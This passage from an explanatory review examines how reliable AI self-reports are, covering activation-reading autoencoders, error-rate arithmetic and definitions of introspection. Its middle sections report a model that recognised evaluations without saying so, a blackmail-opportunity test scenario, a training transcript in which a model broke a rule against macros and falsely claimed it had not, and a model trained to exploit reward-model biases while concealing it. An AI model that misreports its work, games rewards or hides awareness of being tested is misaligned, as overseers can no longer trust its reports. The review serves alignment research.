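| Test | Result if the model learned only the expected answer | Result if the report uses the state |
|---|---|---|
| Change the state but keep the text the same | The report stays the same | The report changes to match |
| Change the model's behaviour without retraining its reports | The report describes the old behaviour | The report follows the new behaviour |
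| Train another model on the same examples | The other model predicts the state equally well | The other model does worse |
| Trace the components behind the report and the behaviour | They have little in common | They overlap |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model may fail the second test because its reports use the state only in familiar conditions. It may pass the third because the other model is too different to predict it well, as Song, Mahowald and Hu pointed out. Even the first test needs a comparison with other states, since Martorell and Bianchi found that a model's ratings of its happiness changed more with its interest than with its happiness. Researchers also need to run these tests on kinds of question left out of training, because a model can learn a separate shortcut for each kind it has practised.

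### Reading activations from outside

If training can distort what a model says about its states, researchers can instead try to read the states without asking it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that turns activations into readable text. It uses two models, both made from copies of the one under study:

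1. The verbalizer receives a single activation, taken from one token at one layer, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and also improves the reconstructor.

The verbalizer has to put information about the activation into its text to score well. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

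Unlike the rewards that shape a chatbot's self-reports, this reward doesn't depend on whether a person finds the description modest, pleasant or convincing. But it doesn't directly reward truth either. False statements about the text remained common in the descriptions throughout training. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and those that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only statements about the text, and nobody can check statements about a model's thinking in the same way.

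Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail the engineer. In the example they give, Opus refuses and its reasoning doesn't mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations include the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

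To measure this more widely, they described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description clearly referred to a test. More than 5% of Opus's responses counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned being tested. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations (4%), but both were about designing evaluations.

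As expected, the measure rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. The descriptions therefore probably reflect something real about how Opus represents its situation.

These rates don't show how strongly the model believed it was being tested. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thought it was in a test 20% of the time, and checking more than 50 tokens would raise the rate. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model's own statements did, apparently because the 50 tokens checked seldom included the relevant passage.

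The researchers give two reasons for preferring the verbalizer's descriptions to asking Opus whether it thought it was being tested. The question might prompt the model to put together clues it hadn't considered while responding, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. The verbalizer sees one activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less material for new inferences, although it could still add something the activation doesn't contain.

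A training transcript from another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, contains a modern counterpart to H59. The instructions prohibited macros, a type of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Anyone could find the false statement by reading the code, but the supposed reason for it is less certain because it rests on the verbalizer's descriptions.

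Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to hide its motives. The researchers had trained it on made-up documents about a fictional paper on the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Automated investigators using the verbalizer could find the cause of the odd behaviour, even without access to the training data. Some descriptions called the behaviour an example of known reward-model biases.

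The result depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from about two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. An investigator who read only the later layer's descriptions could have missed the motive, much as someone who read only Qwen's answers would have missed the injections.

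## What was left unmeasured, and how much weight a report deserves

Some descriptions of a system's internal state come from the system itself, and others come from a second model that reads its activations. Anyone who acts on either kind needs to know how often it is wrong. The builders of the older programs could have measured this error rate much more easily than anyone can for a language model, but they rarely did.

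### What the builders tested

In their 2025 review, Nolte and colleagues looked for architectures that keep a record of their own processing over time and use it to perform better. They screened more than 5,000 search results from 16 databases and found 101 reports on about 35 architectures (the paper's own count varies from 35 to 37). They found a numerical comparison of the same system with and without the technique for only six architectures, about 17%.

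Five of the six systems did better with a record of their own past activity. One, FUNPRO, was a tutoring program that recommended learning resources while its builders made more and more of them unavailable. In one comparison, 98% of its recommendations were valid when it kept a record of its memory events, and 71% when it didn't. The exception, ACT-R, generally got worse at a problem-solving task when it learned from a record of earlier attempts. The record helped only when the researchers randomised the problem or made it smaller.

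Some of the missing comparisons would have been pointless. SCADS, a model of how four- and five-year-olds discover better ways to add, rearranged the steps of its methods in 5% of runs and used its traces to see which variations were more efficient. Without the traces it probably could not have learned, so the test would have compared a working system with a broken one. Its builders instead checked whether it discovered the same strategies as children. Tests of CLARION, another architecture, also compared it with people and looked for the same errors, such as overconfidence in wrong answers, so a system can pass that kind of test because it misjudges itself in the same way people do.

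No study in the review compared one architecture's technique with another's, so the results don't show which approach works best. The test problems were very small. MIDCA looked after plants on a 10-by-10 board of tiles, and the only real-world experiment used a robot that played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe.

Nolte and colleagues found that many designers went back to human psychology for ideas instead of building on earlier programs, and so kept reinventing the same methods. Inconsistent vocabulary probably made this worse. Papers on 21 of the architectures used the word "trace", but in different senses, and papers on others used "monitoring buffer", "self-knowledge" or "replay memory". Few of the designers published their code.

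Many of the architectures outside the 17% were also evaluated, but not in ways that isolated the effect of the self-record. The review also left out programs whose builders didn't present them as cognitive architectures, such as Autognostic, and usually only one person judged each paper. Even the six comparisons, as the review describes them, measured how well a system did its task, not whether its account of itself was correct.

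### Better results from a worse self-model

Better task performance is weak evidence of an accurate self-model, because performance also depends on what happens after the system detects a problem. Suppose programs P and Q each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

- P flags exactly the 20 wrong answers, but its only remedy is to try again by the same method, and it repeats every mistake. It finishes with 80 right.
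- Q flags 40 answers, of which 16 are wrong and 24 are right. It sends them all to a stronger program, which corrects 15 of the 16 and leaves the 24 alone. Q finishes with 95 right.

P predicts its own errors perfectly but gains nothing from doing so. Q misses four errors and raises 24 false alarms, but anyone who compared only the final scores would conclude that Q predicted its own errors better.

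Both patterns have real counterparts. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) cites a system that translates mathematics problems into equations and calls on a more powerful language model when it detects a likely error. Its error detection had a precision of 0.488, so fewer than half of the errors it flagged were real, yet the system reached an overall accuracy of 0.877. The paper also cites a theorem that, for programs that assign labels to items, even a very accurate error detector may not improve the final labels if the program's only response is to pick a different one. For example, a program that detects that a photo doesn't show a dog must still work out which other animal it shows.

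Shakarian suggests judging an error signal by how well the larger system performs with it. That makes sense for a developer who only wants better answers, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to believe the signal, because Q's flags would be wrong 60% of the time no matter how good the stronger program was.

A task score can also rise simply because the system does more work. In a small test, Cao and colleagues' controller for Claude scored almost as well when it retried randomly chosen questions as when it used the model's confidence. A version with random or shuffled self-reports is therefore a more informative comparison than one with none, because it does the same amount of extra work.

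### Names that claim too much

Calling one of these signals "self-knowledge" makes it sound more accurate than anyone has shown it to be. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics" and warned AI researchers that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands. His test, described in Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026), is to rename the procedure something like G0034 and see whether the claim is still convincing. An essay on the website Read the Sequences quotes another of his examples, a program stating that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND turns the statement into IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which "looks much more dubious".

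Some of the names that Nolte and colleagues collected, including "mental sensation" and "feeling of confidence", would fare badly under this treatment. Meta-AQUA's "explanations" would do better, because someone who had never seen the word could still observe that a certain data structure determined which repairs the program made, and that the program then made different predictions about dogs.

The same test works on "introspection" and "awareness". Without those words, Lindsey's main finding is that adding a concept's vector to a model's activations led the model to say it had detected something and name the concept in about 20% of trials. That is still surprising, but it no longer suggests that the model has a general ability to look inward, which the experiment didn't test.

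Researchers who use these words usually defend them with a functional definition, which specifies what a system has to do and leaves open whether it feels anything. Nolte and colleagues call a system's accessible models of its own processing "metacognitive experiences", using "experience" in only one of two senses distinguished by the philosopher Ned Block. The sense they mean covers representing the fact that food is spicy and using it to plan on adding yoghurt, but not what spiciness is like to taste. They considered the more neutral word "meta-representation" but found it too broad, because it also covers things that have nothing to do with self-knowledge, such as a mental picture of an apple icon, which is a representation of a representation.

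Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, write "internal states" instead of "mental states" for the same reason. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause it. This definition excludes some fluent accounts. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It had no way of doing so, and they conclude that it was most likely imitating human writers.

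Their other example shows a limit of this defence. Comșa and Shanahan say a model introspects when it infers its temperature setting from its own text, but Lindsey's definition excludes this because the information passes through the model's output. Both definitions are functional and clearly stated, but a reader told only that a model "introspected" can't tell which definition the model met.

The problem extends to other terms. One definition of "metacognitive confidence" that Liu and colleagues mention is a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. By that definition, a model that is certain of many false claims has high metacognitive confidence.

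A simpler mechanism can also produce the behaviour that a functional definition requires. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial to the injection experiment. They left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing unusual", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

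Singh and colleagues point out that, under the original scoring, Llama would have much stronger introspection than the Claude models Lindsey tested. What Llama did seems better described as responding to unusual conditions. Singh and colleagues think Lindsey's conclusion that models can track changes to their internal states is too strong. They accept that Lindsey defines introspective awareness functionally, but argue that meeting such a definition doesn't justify the stronger meaning the term suggests.

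Functional definitions therefore work well for someone who reads the whole paper. But a reader who sees only the title, or only a chatbot's own claim to be introspecting, can mistake the name for the ability, like McDermott's programmer.

### How much one report changes the odds

A user may want to know how much a single report should change their mind. Suppose a company uses a model to process 10,000 refund requests, and something goes wrong in the model's internal processing for 1% of them. The model reports a problem in 20% of the faulty cases, about the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts under the best conditions. It also falsely reports a problem in 1% of the sound cases.

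| | Model reports a problem | Model reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Sound cases | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 119 | 9,881 | 10,000 |

Only 20 of the 119 reports are correct, so a report raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 17%, but is still probably wrong. The model misses most faults, so the absence of a report lowers the probability only to 80/9,881, or about 0.8%, and "I notice nothing unusual" provides almost no reassurance here.

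In general, if p is the share of faulty cases, h is the rate of correct reports in those cases and f is the rate of false alarms in sound ones, then

P(fault | report) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p. If half of the trials in an experiment contained an injection, about 95% of the reports would be correct with the same h and f. The same model can therefore look reliable in the laboratory and produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

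The weight a report deserves depends just as heavily on f, the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure when false alarms are rare. Lindsey saw none in 100 trials. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so 100 trials are too few to comfortably rule that rate out. At 3%, the company would get 297 false alarms for its 20 correct reports, so only 6% of reports would be correct. At 0.1%, 67% would be. To rule out anything above 0.1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

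The 20% figure is probably optimistic, because it comes from strong, artificial injections, and ordinary malfunctions may trigger a report less often. If real faults triggered a report 2% of the time, a report would raise the probability of a fault only from 1% to 2%. A fault that made the model less willing to report problems could reduce the value of its reports even further.

Asking again may not help much either. Two independent reports would raise the probability to about 80%. But if some feature of the conversation caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another when the user repeats the question, so the second report will add very little.

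### When a report is worth acting on

Whether a 17% chance of a fault justifies a check depends on how much the fault and the check cost. If a fault costs L, and a check costs C and always catches the fault in time, the company should check whenever the probability of a fault is greater than C/L. If each fault costs $1,000, a 17% chance justifies a check that costs less than $170.

| Cost of a check | Check if the probability exceeds | After a report, with 1% false alarms (17%) | After a report, with 3% false alarms (6%) | After silence (0.8%) |
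|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5% | Check | Check | Check |
| $50 | 5% | Check | Check | Don't check |
| $100 | 10% | Check | Don't check | Don't check |
| $200 | 20% | Don't check | Don't check | Don't check |

At $5, the company should check every request, and at $200 it should check none, so the model's reports make no difference either way. Information, like a computation, has value only if it could change the decision.

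At $50 per check, the reports are useful even though most of them are wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company spends $5,950 on 119 checks and avoids $20,000 in losses. Checking everything would cost $500,000 and avoid $100,000 in losses. But the 80 faults that the model didn't report still cost the company $80,000, so it would be a mistake to drop other safeguards just because the model can report problems.

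At $100, the decision depends on the false-alarm rate. Following up the reports avoids $20,000 in losses, but it costs $11,900 if the rate is 1% and $31,700 if it is 3%. A test with 100 clean trials has too few to tell which rate is correct.

### A test for each kind of report

These calculations need error rates, and each of the four kinds of self-report needs a different method for measuring them. Each also needs a control, because a model can often produce a correct report without using the information the report seems to express.

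For confidence reports, the control is a predictor that sees only the question. If it predicts mistakes as well as the model's confidence does, the model may just be recognising hard questions. Comparisons between models need a further correction, because a model's ability at the task also affects how well its confidence appears to separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues describe a standard correction from psychology, the ratio meta-d′/d′, where d′ measures task performance and meta-d′ measures that separation on the same scale. A ratio near 1 means the confidence reports use about as much information as the answers did.

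For disposition reports, the outside predictor should be as similar to the model as possible, as in Song and colleagues' comparisons between nearly identical models. Explanations need a control like Nisbett and Wilson's, in which someone who didn't make the decision guesses the reasons for it. State reports need the most controls, since the wrong state or something odd in the prompt can cause the report.

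The following table is the author's synthesis of these tests, and no single source proposes it.

| Kind of report | Compare it with | Control | What a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence report | How often the model is right at each level of stated confidence, on new questions | A predictor that sees only the question | Relying on the stated confidence for similar questions until the model changes |
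| Explanation | How the answer changes when researchers change the stated cause, and when they change other possible causes | Reasons guessed by another model that sees the same question and answer | Predicting how the answer would change if that cause were different |
| State report | A state that researchers set or measured before asking | Changes to other states, changes to the prompt alone, and enough unaltered trials to estimate false alarms | Treating the report as evidence about that kind of state, in that model, with that wording |
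| Disposition report | Behaviour over many separate conversations that don't contain the report | A very similar model given the same examples of behaviour | Predicting behaviour in similar situations, and crediting the model with privileged access only if it beats the control |
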